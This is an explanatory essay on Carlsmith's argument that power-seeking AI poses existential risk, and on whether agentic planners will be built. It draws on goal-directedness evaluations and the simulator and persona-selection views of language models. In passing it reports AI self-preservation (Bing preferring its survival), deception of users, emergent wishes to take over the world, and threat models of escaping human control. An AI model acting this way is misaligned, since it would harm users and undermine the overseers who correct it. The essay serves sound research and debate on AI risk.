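# Doubts that agentic, strategically aware AI will be built, and how much they lower estimates of AI risk

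## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and where agency enters it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically and permanently reduces the value humanity's future could have. Extinction is one form, and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of events may be another. Some of the most detailed arguments for this risk concern AI systems that pursue objectives, plan how to reach them and understand how power works among people. Many useful systems do none of this. A program can translate documents or classify proteins very well without planning anything. The size of the risk therefore depends partly on how much of the estimated danger would remain if AI never became a goal-pursuing planner.

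In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, split his risk estimate into six premises and gave each a probability. A single overall probability would not show how much of the estimate depends on planning. He chose 2070 as his horizon because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were right. His main arguments do not depend on that date, but his probabilities do, and he notes that a later date would raise them.

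### Why a planner would seek power

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents reach many different objectives in a given environment, such as money, computing capacity, social influence and control of infrastructure. A system that plans towards an objective, and understands the world well enough to see what more power would make possible, has a reason to gain and keep power even if nobody gave it power as a goal. Philosophers call this reason instrumental because power is a means to something else. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that systems with very different objectives all have this reason. Drawing on earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, Carlsmith lists the intermediate goals one would expect: self-preservation, protecting one's present objectives from change, better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources.

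Carlsmith illustrates the point with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to take control of objects, because it helped them hide. They locked blocks in place as barricades, and once the seekers had learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. The experiment is weak evidence about planners in the real world, as Carlsmith partly concedes, because it is unclear how much planning the players did and the researchers were not trying to discourage them from grabbing resources.

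Not every fault in an AI system's objectives leads to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to town A and none to town B, against its designers' intentions. People in town B may suffer badly, but the fault doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who came to disconnect it.

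Agency matters so much to Carlsmith's total because a system that seeks power is harder to contain and correct. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he observes, but it is not trying to stay where it is. Similarly, when an AI system that does not seek power goes wrong, the power it already has limits the harm it can do, and it does not fight to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. A strategic planner with bad objectives can gain more power and work against the people trying to stop it.

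This argument is about relative difficulty, and it has weaknesses. Pathogens and computer viruses have no plans, yet they spread despite efforts to remove them. Carlsmith mentions them in a footnote as a closer analogy than contamination, though they still lack the relevant intelligence. The limit on harm also depends on how much power people give the system. If a government has already handed a system control of its power grid or weapons, that system can do a lot of harm without seeking more power. The argument suggests that failures without power-seeking are easier to survive, but not that they are harmless.

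Critics have objected most strongly to the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will go after it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often treated as one: that power may raise the chance that an agent reaches its goals, that agents will pursue power, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Carlsmith had answered a similar objection in 2021 by pointing out that power-seeking depends on how easy power is to get. Most people will not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.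 This does not show that an AI system's other values would give way if gaining power meant disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith has since moved some way towards his critics. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides the conditions for dangerous power-seeking into three groups. Some concern agency. For instance, the system's plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to them. Others concern motivation. The system must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from stolen computing capacity. The last group concerns whether seeking power is better for the system than its best alternative, all things considered. Carlsmith writes that his earlier work had left this question, known as instrumental convergence, "too amorphous".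 He expects the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, to hold by default, but he is much less sure about the last group.

So agency is necessary but not sufficient for the central version of the worry. Thorstad's objection applies to systems that already plan and understand power, and it would remain even if every doubt about agency were mistaken.

### The six premises and their product

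Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world.

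Each credence (subjective probability) below assumes that all the premises above it are true, so the credences can be multiplied. The 80% in the second row, for example, is the chance of strong incentives if APS systems become feasible.

| Premise: by 2070 ... | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
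| 3. Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
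| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the product of the six probabilities most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would avoid seeking power in unintended ways in all circumstances. He is far less certain how difficult it is to build one that behaves acceptably in the circumstances it will actually meet, particularly when testing, regulation and legal liability give developers reasons to be careful. On premise 5, he stresses that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He leans towards premise 4 because many actors will deploy such systems and some will be reckless, although he also expects early accidents to serve as warnings. He admits he has not thought much about premise 6.

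The decimal in 5.1% is only there to show the arithmetic; Carlsmith reports about 5% and calls his numbers unstable. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had most in mind. He also worries that long chains of premises mislead, because people may be reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so that every added step lowers the product. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. This version drops the separate premise about incentives and, because it no longer takes strong incentives for granted, lowers the credence on the difficulty of alignment from 40% to 35%. The product is 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, close to the original. He says the check is a mild one because he had grown used to thinking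 in six steps.

Carlsmith's 5% is the probability of catastrophe from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. It leaves out catastrophes in which AI puts too much power into the wrong human hands, and those in which faulty objectives do damage without any power-seeking. An estimate of the total risk from AI would have to add both. Even for power-seeking alone, the product of the six premises' probabilities is a lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen with one of the premises false. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive to do so, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

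Carlsmith has since raised his total. In a note of May 2022 he put it at more than 10%, but he gave no new credences for the individual premises, so readers cannot tell whether he had become more confident about agency, the difficulty of alignment or something else. In November 2025, when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure is consistent with the 2022 one but covers a broader risk, since he sets no end date and does not confine it to power-seeking. He also does not split it into premises. The 2021 credences therefore remain the useful ones for seeing what agency contributes, although Carlsmith now considers the total they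 yield too low.

### Two places where agency enters

The agency premise is the claim that highly capable AI will be agentic and strategically aware. It has no row of its own in the table, and premises 1 (timelines) and 2 (incentives) each contain part of it.

The timelines premise is that by 2070 it will be possible, at a bearable cost, to build a system with all three APS properties. Carlsmith's 65% therefore combines a forecast about capability with a judgement about agency, without separating them. Nearly all the evidence he cites is about capability. It includes forecasts from the site Metaculus, surveys in which experts estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a model by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, that gave more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. Readers can't tell from this evidence how much of the remaining 35% is doubt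 that machines will be so capable, and how much is doubt that capable machines can be planners.

The incentives premise isolates agency far better. Here Carlsmith assumes that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general, which leaves only the question of whether anyone has strong reason to automate them with strategically aware planners. He uses "incentives" broadly. If the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants them to be flammable. Similarly, there are strong incentives to build APS systems if planning is itself useful, if the most efficient training methods happen to produce planners, or if planning arises unintentionally in sophisticated systems.

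Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the incentives premise comes mainly from the possibility that planning combined with strategic awareness is less useful than it looks. Collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, might do the same tasks. He is also wary of his own intuition that a given task "obviously" requires a given ability. He expects systems without the APS properties to play a large part in the economy in any case. The premise is false only if they are more or less the only systems that matter.

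Sceptics about agency can thus object to either of two premises. Those who think no affordable method will turn a text-predicting network into a real planner should lower their credence in the timelines premise. Those who think planners can be built, but expect companies to be content with specialised services, should lower their credence in the incentives premise. A reader who lowers both for the same reason has counted one doubt twice, because the credence on incentives is already conditional on APS systems being feasible to build. Someone who thinks AI progress will be slow should also lower the timelines credence, but that isn't a doubt about agency. Because the credences are multiplied together, lowering either one lowers the product by the same proportion, if the credences further down the table stay the same.

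### Other arguments that need the same premise

Thorstad calls Carlsmith's argument a leading formulation of a more general "argument from power-seeking" and cites related versions by Bostrom, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. He restates the six premises without Carlsmith's conditions, which suits a discussion of whether each is true, but one could not multiply the probabilities of premises stated this way. He also notes that many of these arguments assume it is useful to model artificial agents as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious. This difficulty is close to the one the sceptics raise, but he does not pursue it.

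In a survey in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) treat the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows a similar chain from misaligned systems through power-seeking to disempowerment, but it uses situational awareness where Carlsmith uses strategic awareness. Situational awareness means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence, uses Carlsmith's model as its framework and makes agency a separate variable.

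The same condition appears in news coverage of present systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The article lists long-term autonomous planning first among the abilities that would have to improve a great deal before they could. It also says that some recent AI agents have already acted autonomously and maliciously.

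## What counts as agentic planning and strategic awareness

Whether a recent AI agent counts as a planner for the purposes of the risk argument depends on the definition, and Carlsmith's is broader than many readers would expect. He thinks that agentic planning, in which a system uses a model of the world to plan and act towards its objectives, is close to plain agency. He stresses planning because people loosely say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but would hardly say that it is planning to.

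His central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. The person has a model of the world that represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and chooses actions whose outcomes rate highly by certain criteria, which are the person's objectives.

People dispute whether even humans really think like this. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by requiring only that a system do something "close enough" to justify predicting its behaviour from its goals, how it represents its situation and which actions would achieve those goals. It can run any algorithm that meets this standard.

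To be strategically aware, a system must also plan using models that are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. Roughly, it could work out about as well as a human could what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and the "close enough" standard applies here too.

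The definition requires less than readers may assume. A planner needs no explicit objective function (a formula inside the system that scores outcomes), and it need not maximise expected utility. Its objectives can be complicated, short-term or different from one situation to the next. It can wait for a task, finish it and stop. It need not learn or modify itself once in use, and its plans may concern only how to divide up its own thinking. It can also be made up of many interacting parts, none of which plans on its own. Carlsmith does not assume that people could easily tell whether a system is planning.

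### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five systems that don't involve language. The judgments about planning are Carlsmith's. He judges strategic awareness only for AlphaGo and self-driving cars, and he says he has not investigated the cars. The other entries in the strategic awareness column follow from the same reasoning.

| System | Agentic planning? | Strategic awareness? | Reason |
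|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | It reacts to the temperature without using a model of the world to choose between outcomes. |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | Yes | No | It looks ahead through possible moves, but its model covers only the Go board. |
| MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games | Yes | No | It learns its own model of each game and plans with it, but the model covers only the game. |
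| Self-driving car | Yes, for various existing ones | Probably not | It plans a route and predicts nearby traffic, and neither model is broad enough to represent power over people. |
| AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft | Unclear | No | It carries out long and flexible strategies, but may not do so by representing their distant consequences. |

Language models are harder to classify, because their output can look like a plan whether or not planning produced it. If someone types the opening words of an excellent business plan and a text-predicting model writes the rest, Carlsmith does not count this as agentic planning, because the model did not choose its words to promote an objective of its own. A similar model might do something like planning as it generates text, but he notes that the output alone need not reveal this.

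The definition of agentic planning does not require any particular range of actions, so a system that can only answer questions may still be a planner. It would be one if it chose its answers for their expected effect on the reader, or if it worked out which calculations to run before replying. A system that went straight from question to answer would not be a planner.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, proposed a shorter definition in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He suggested that an APS system is one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that this definition would include oracle-like systems, which he wanted to exclude. These systems can generate plans but do not use that ability to pursue objectives.

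In a fully automated company, one module might forecast sales, another draft contracts and a third check invoices, without any of them planning. If a supplier fails and the company finds another, renegotiates and still meets its target, we can predict its behavior well from its objectives, so the company counts as a planner. Garfinkel agreed that it may be fair to say such a company plans, but he suggested in his Open Philanthropy review that the definition might be better if it excluded loose networks of thousands of models. Comparisons with human psychology may mislead in those cases, and comparisons with institutions may be more useful. Keeping people in the loop also looks more promising when the danger comes from how the parts interact. Carlsmith agreed that Google is an agent in some sense, yet nothing like a very powerful human. He hesitated to exclude modular systems because he did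 not want readers to conclude that modularity removes the whole problem.

Suppose a chat model can explain, as well as an informed person could, what an AI system would gain from more computing power. It has the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, but it isn't strategically aware unless it uses that knowledge to make plans. If it writes a travel itinerary, the user carries out the plan, so this alone doesn't make the model an agentic planner. It would be one if it chose its words to bring about an outcome, such as a high rating from the user.

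A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. When someone asks it to repair a program, it reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. This can count as agentic planning even though someone else set the task and it ends within the hour. Under the "close enough" standard, it counts if "it will do what gets the tests to pass" predicts the agent's behaviour in situations that nobody prepared it for. The prediction does well if the agent finds another repair when the obvious one is impossible, and badly if it repeats the failed edit or drifts to something else. Strategic awareness would take broader knowledge of power than an agent has when it represents that an administrator's password would open more files and uses this in its plan.

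### Internal structure or successful prediction

AlphaStar shows that the "close enough" standard is ambiguous. Its strategies are so flexible that a human opponent might do well to predict its behavior by treating it as a planner. Carlsmith still leaves the case open, because he is unsure how close the program comes to representing long-term consequences and acting in light of them. The standard thus mixes two ideas of agency that philosophers usually keep apart, one based on whether treating a system as a planner helps predict its behavior and the other on what happens inside the system.

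Realists hold that an agent is something with the right internal structure. In the simple version that Donald Davidson made influential in the 1960s, a person acts when a belief and a desire cause the behaviour in the right way. For example, someone takes an umbrella because they want to stay dry and believe it will rain. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that this leaves out intentions. People can rationally resist a desire, but an intention stays in force until they have reason to reconsider it, and it leads them to form further intentions about how to carry it out. On Bratman's view, an AI system could model the world and rank outcomes but still fall short of agency, because it doesn't settle on a course of action and stick to it.

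Instrumentalists count something as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behavior well. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described a strategy of treating an object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what such an agent would do. Dennett thinks an object is an agent if this strategy reliably produces many good predictions, that there is no other sense of being an agent, and that we don't first have to find representations inside the object.

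The choice between instrumentalism and realism matters greatly for language models. A language-model agent might book a trip, find that the airline has cancelled the flight, and rebook. An instrumentalist will call it a planner if treating it as one keeps predicting what it does, even though the network learned by predicting text. For a realist, the answer depends on what produced the rebooking. If the network has no lasting state that works like an intention, and only continues a text in which a competent assistant rebooks flights, a sceptic can accept that it succeeds every time and still deny that it is an agent. The argument that language models merely simulate agents relies heavily on realism.

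Either view can support or weaken the case for AI agency. If a small change of wording turns a cautious assistant into a reckless one, a single set of objectives will predict the network's behavior badly, even if the intentional stance works well for each separate run. Realism can support the case for agency if researchers look inside a network and find representations of its surroundings, a goal and the next few steps towards it.

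Carlsmith's standard is reasonable because estimating risk ultimately depends on predicting what a system will do. But the predictions that matter most are about situations nobody has tested, such as a real opportunity to escape human control. A system that would make plans to gain power and one that has only learned good habits for ordinary tasks could both have a good record on those tasks. Evidence about internal structure can help tell them apart, so even an instrumentalist has reason to want it.

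### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to replace such judgements with measurements. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) called behaviour goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many "sparse" reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations, and tested this idea in toy environments. Measures based on performance are hard to interpret for language models, since a poor result may mean that the model is not pursuing the goal or that it lacks the ability.

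Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose random choices would produce a tower of 15 cm, and the model could build one of 18 cm if it used all its abilities but builds one of 17 cm. It has gained 2 of a possible 3 cm over chance, so its score is about 0.67. A weak model can perform a task badly and still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has.

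The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, and ran each model 30 times on each task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The researchers first gave each model the measuring job alone and recorded its errors, to find out what it could do. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task.

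Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output stated that it should probably measure each block several times, but the model then measured each only once. The larger task's length did not fully explain the drop, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

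These results cover models from early 2025 and earlier. Everitt and colleagues left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these often made up the environment's replies. A more basic limit is that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. The researchers point out that training may also have taught a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and either could make it take too few measurements. A model with a low score may therefore still have other objectives, and the worry about power-seeking is largely about objectives that nobody put in the prompt.

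In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it navigate to a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, usually with walls in the way. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt.

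They then trained probes, small programs for reading information from a network's internal activity. One probe identified what a square contained with about 70% to 75% accuracy, and it placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map that the probe recovered. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the recovered map, so some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may be errors about where things are. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, against 25% for guessing. At best, it predicted the next five moves in a row 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing.

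This suggests that the model plans with an internal map but does not establish it, because a probe may find information that a network contains but does not use. On average, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered map, although one would expect the reverse if the map guided them. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they had to reduce a blurred position to a single square. When they altered the model's internal activity, its behaviour changed only if they altered every layer at once, and they leave open whether the map guides the moves.

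Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that examining either a system's behaviour or its internals can establish goal-directedness as an objective property. Their main target is a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, which rates a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising a given goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. Examining a system's internals is also problematic, because researchers must still decide which goal they are looking for. Wanting to win a tennis match is different from wanting to win it by a certain margin, but the two often lead to the same play.

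They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. That is enough for Carlsmith's standard, which requires only a good enough fit. The tennis problem is harder to dismiss, because predictions about power-seeking depend on differences like the one between "win the match" and "win the match without cheating". These two goals may predict the same behaviour for years, until there is a safe opportunity to cheat.

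### Loose and strict definitions

Reviewers who disagreed sharply about the size of the risk made similar complaints about Carlsmith's terms. Thorstad, whose risk estimate was far lower than Carlsmith's, wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much a system must understand to be strategically aware. Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose estimate was far higher than Carlsmith's, also wanted a more precise definition of strategic awareness.

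Garfinkel's complaints in his Open Philanthropy review were the most detailed. By planning he meant, roughly, using an internal simulation to improve one's way of behaving. A chess program that learned to protect its queen by playing enough real games would not need planning in this sense. He also could not see how a simple network that passes information in one direction, with fixed internal settings, could plan at all. Carlsmith answered that such a network could still simulate the results of several actions before choosing one, which was what he, unlike Garfinkel, meant by planning.

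Garfinkel was also wary of the word "objectives", because it makes readers picture a single-minded activist. His example was a couch potato who thinks about going to the gym and decides to stay in. This person plans and knows what power is, but is no threat. Carlsmith accepted that the couch potato meets his definition, but replied that the hard part is building a system that is equally harmless and far better than humans at science or strategy. He admitted that some excellent scientists are like couch potatoes in this respect, which weakens his reply.

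If the definition of planning is loose enough to include a Go program, the claim that advanced AI will plan is easy to accept but gives little reason to expect power-seeking. Such a planner may have only short-lived objectives, drop its plans halfway or never consider taking power. Requiring strategic awareness and advanced capability narrows the class of systems, but much of the doubt then applies to the later premises about what those systems will do.

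Carlsmith's 2025 conditions on agency and motivation amount to a stricter definition. A language model that can plan does not meet them if something other than planning produces its output, and neither does an AI that understands how it could take power but never considers doing so. A system that meets all the conditions is much closer to seeking power, but fewer systems will meet them. The commercial case for such systems is also less certain on at least one point. Carlsmith sees no strong argument that planning over unlimited periods would be commercially useful, and he thinks many useful tasks are short.

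An estimate of AI risk can use either a loose or a strict definition of planning, as long as it uses the same one throughout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that planners in the loose sense become common and a 45% chance that planners in the strict sense do, and that only strict planners can cause a catastrophe. If they cause one in 12% of the cases where they become common, the risk is 45% × 12%, or 5.4%. Under the loose definition, the 12% falls to 6%, because strict planners become common in only half of the cases where loose planners do, and 90% × 6% is again 5.4%. Changing the definition partway gives the wrong total. Someone who accepts 90% because even Go programs plan, and then 12% because strict planners are dangerous, gets 10.8%, twice the correct figure. A sceptic who uses the strict definition to doubt that there will be agents, and then multiplies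 by the 6% that belongs to the loose one, gets 2.7%, half the correct figure.

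## The argument that language models simulate agents rather than act as agents

Many sceptics accept that a language model can write an excellent plan, and even carry one out with tools, but deny that the model has goals. They base this on how the models are trained. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher Janus (2022) gives the example of the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields four exercises: predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

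A pretrained model can write text of any length if a program repeatedly picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model on the result. Chatbots work this way too, with the model continuing the assistant's part of a conversation.

### From predicting text to having no goals

The sceptical argument has four steps.

1. Pretraining rewards the model only for predicting text.
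2. People with very different goals wrote that text and filled it with characters who have different goals again, so a good predictor has to model many agents.
3. When the model's output pursues a goal, the goal belongs to the character that the model is simulating at that moment. The same model would write the character's worst enemy just as readily.
4. The model itself therefore has no stable objective for which power would be useful.

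Janus calls such a model a simulator and compares it to the laws of physics, which govern how people behave and how rocks fall without sharing anyone's aims.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the second step in a toy world. He invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who had written each one. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple probe of the network's internal activity identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for the first kind, it wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time.

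Something similar happens in networks trained on real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that neuron's value. So the second step is well supported, at least for simple traits. Andreas concludes that his toy network as a whole is not an agent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next, although it is easy to make it act like one of the writers in its training data.

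For the third step, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the game of twenty questions in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot picks nothing and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, sees the solution and regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think that a conversation similarly narrows the range of characters the chatbot could be playing, but that the model never commits to one. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

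One could reply that the model does have the goal of predicting text well. Janus answers that an agent with this goal would try to make its future text easier to predict, improve itself and resist being shut down. Pretraining encourages none of this, because the model's predictions never become part of the text it has to predict next, so they have no consequences that training could reward.

This is a strong point about pretraining, but what training rewards does not fully determine what a network learns. Janus makes the simulator claim only for a model that is "inner-aligned", meaning that it learned to predict and did not pick up some other objective that happened to score well. The fourth step therefore needs evidence from inside trained models, not just an argument about the loss.

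### Role-play that acts through tools

Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can send email or use the web, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". They imagine a chatbot deceiving a user into sending real money to a real bank account. The user would take little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. They think a system with internet access that plays a character who wants to survive could do at least as much harm as a real person under serious threat.

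So the sceptics' conclusion does not follow from the fourth step, because that step is about the model and the risk argument is about whatever acts in the world. A character who pursues an objective has the same instrumental reasons to gain power as anybody else with that objective, and a capable model can work out how the character would act on them. Janus holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. If so, better simulators can produce better planners. Under Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, a system that reliably played such a planner through tools would itself count as a planner.

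The simulator view still gives two reasons to worry less. A character disappears when the conversation ends, so its plans may not last long enough for gaining power to help them. The model also has no reason to protect a character or control its own prompt, since pretraining never rewarded it for doing so, and people can replace the character's goal by changing the prompt. But both reasons depend partly on how people run the model. Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to an object by writing it down in a monologue hidden from the user. A language-model agent that keeps a file of notes commits to its goal in much the same way.

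### What reinforcement learning changes

The first step is true of pretraining but not of what usually follows. In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the score may depend on whether the program passes its tests. Training now rewards the model for the consequences of its output, so Janus's argument about pretraining no longer applies. Shanahan and colleagues focus on pretrained models and say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects their view. They write that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down, but they still find it useful to describe chatbots trained this way as playing roles.

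Reinforcement learning can create agents without any text to imitate. Networks that started from random settings have learned to play chess and Go better than any human, without seeing any human games, so whatever agency they have cannot come from simulating a character. A language model is different because pretraining has already taught it to simulate many agents, and post-training might only select one of them.

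*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends the most developed recent version of the simulator view. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They propose that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this character. They expect training to reuse the model's existing machinery for simulating people because that is simpler than building an agent from scratch, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

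The best evidence for the simulator view comes from how models generalise. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary coding requests led it to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code doesn't require such wishes, but someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad change disappears. Researchers have also found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this effect and responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. These results are hard to explain unless models have something like a character that training can shift.

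They do not show that the character is all there is. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model has no goals of its own and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. At the other, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism that selects characters. If a company trained a model to keep users talking, for example, the model could learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though no character in it had that goal.

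In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's unfinished message, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. The message said that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that the model prefers and one that it strongly dislikes. When heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favored the outcome that led to the preferred task across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails. The pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50% of the time.

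Post-training had evidently made the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant did not write. This counts against a strict simulator view, under which the model should have treated the coin as fair. A defender could answer that the model was now writing a story that favours its main character, and Marks and colleagues do discuss the possibility that a simulated author or narrative steers events. But even then, knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict the system. Other observations support the simulator view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. An agent with hidden goals might have shown more of them outside its usual role.

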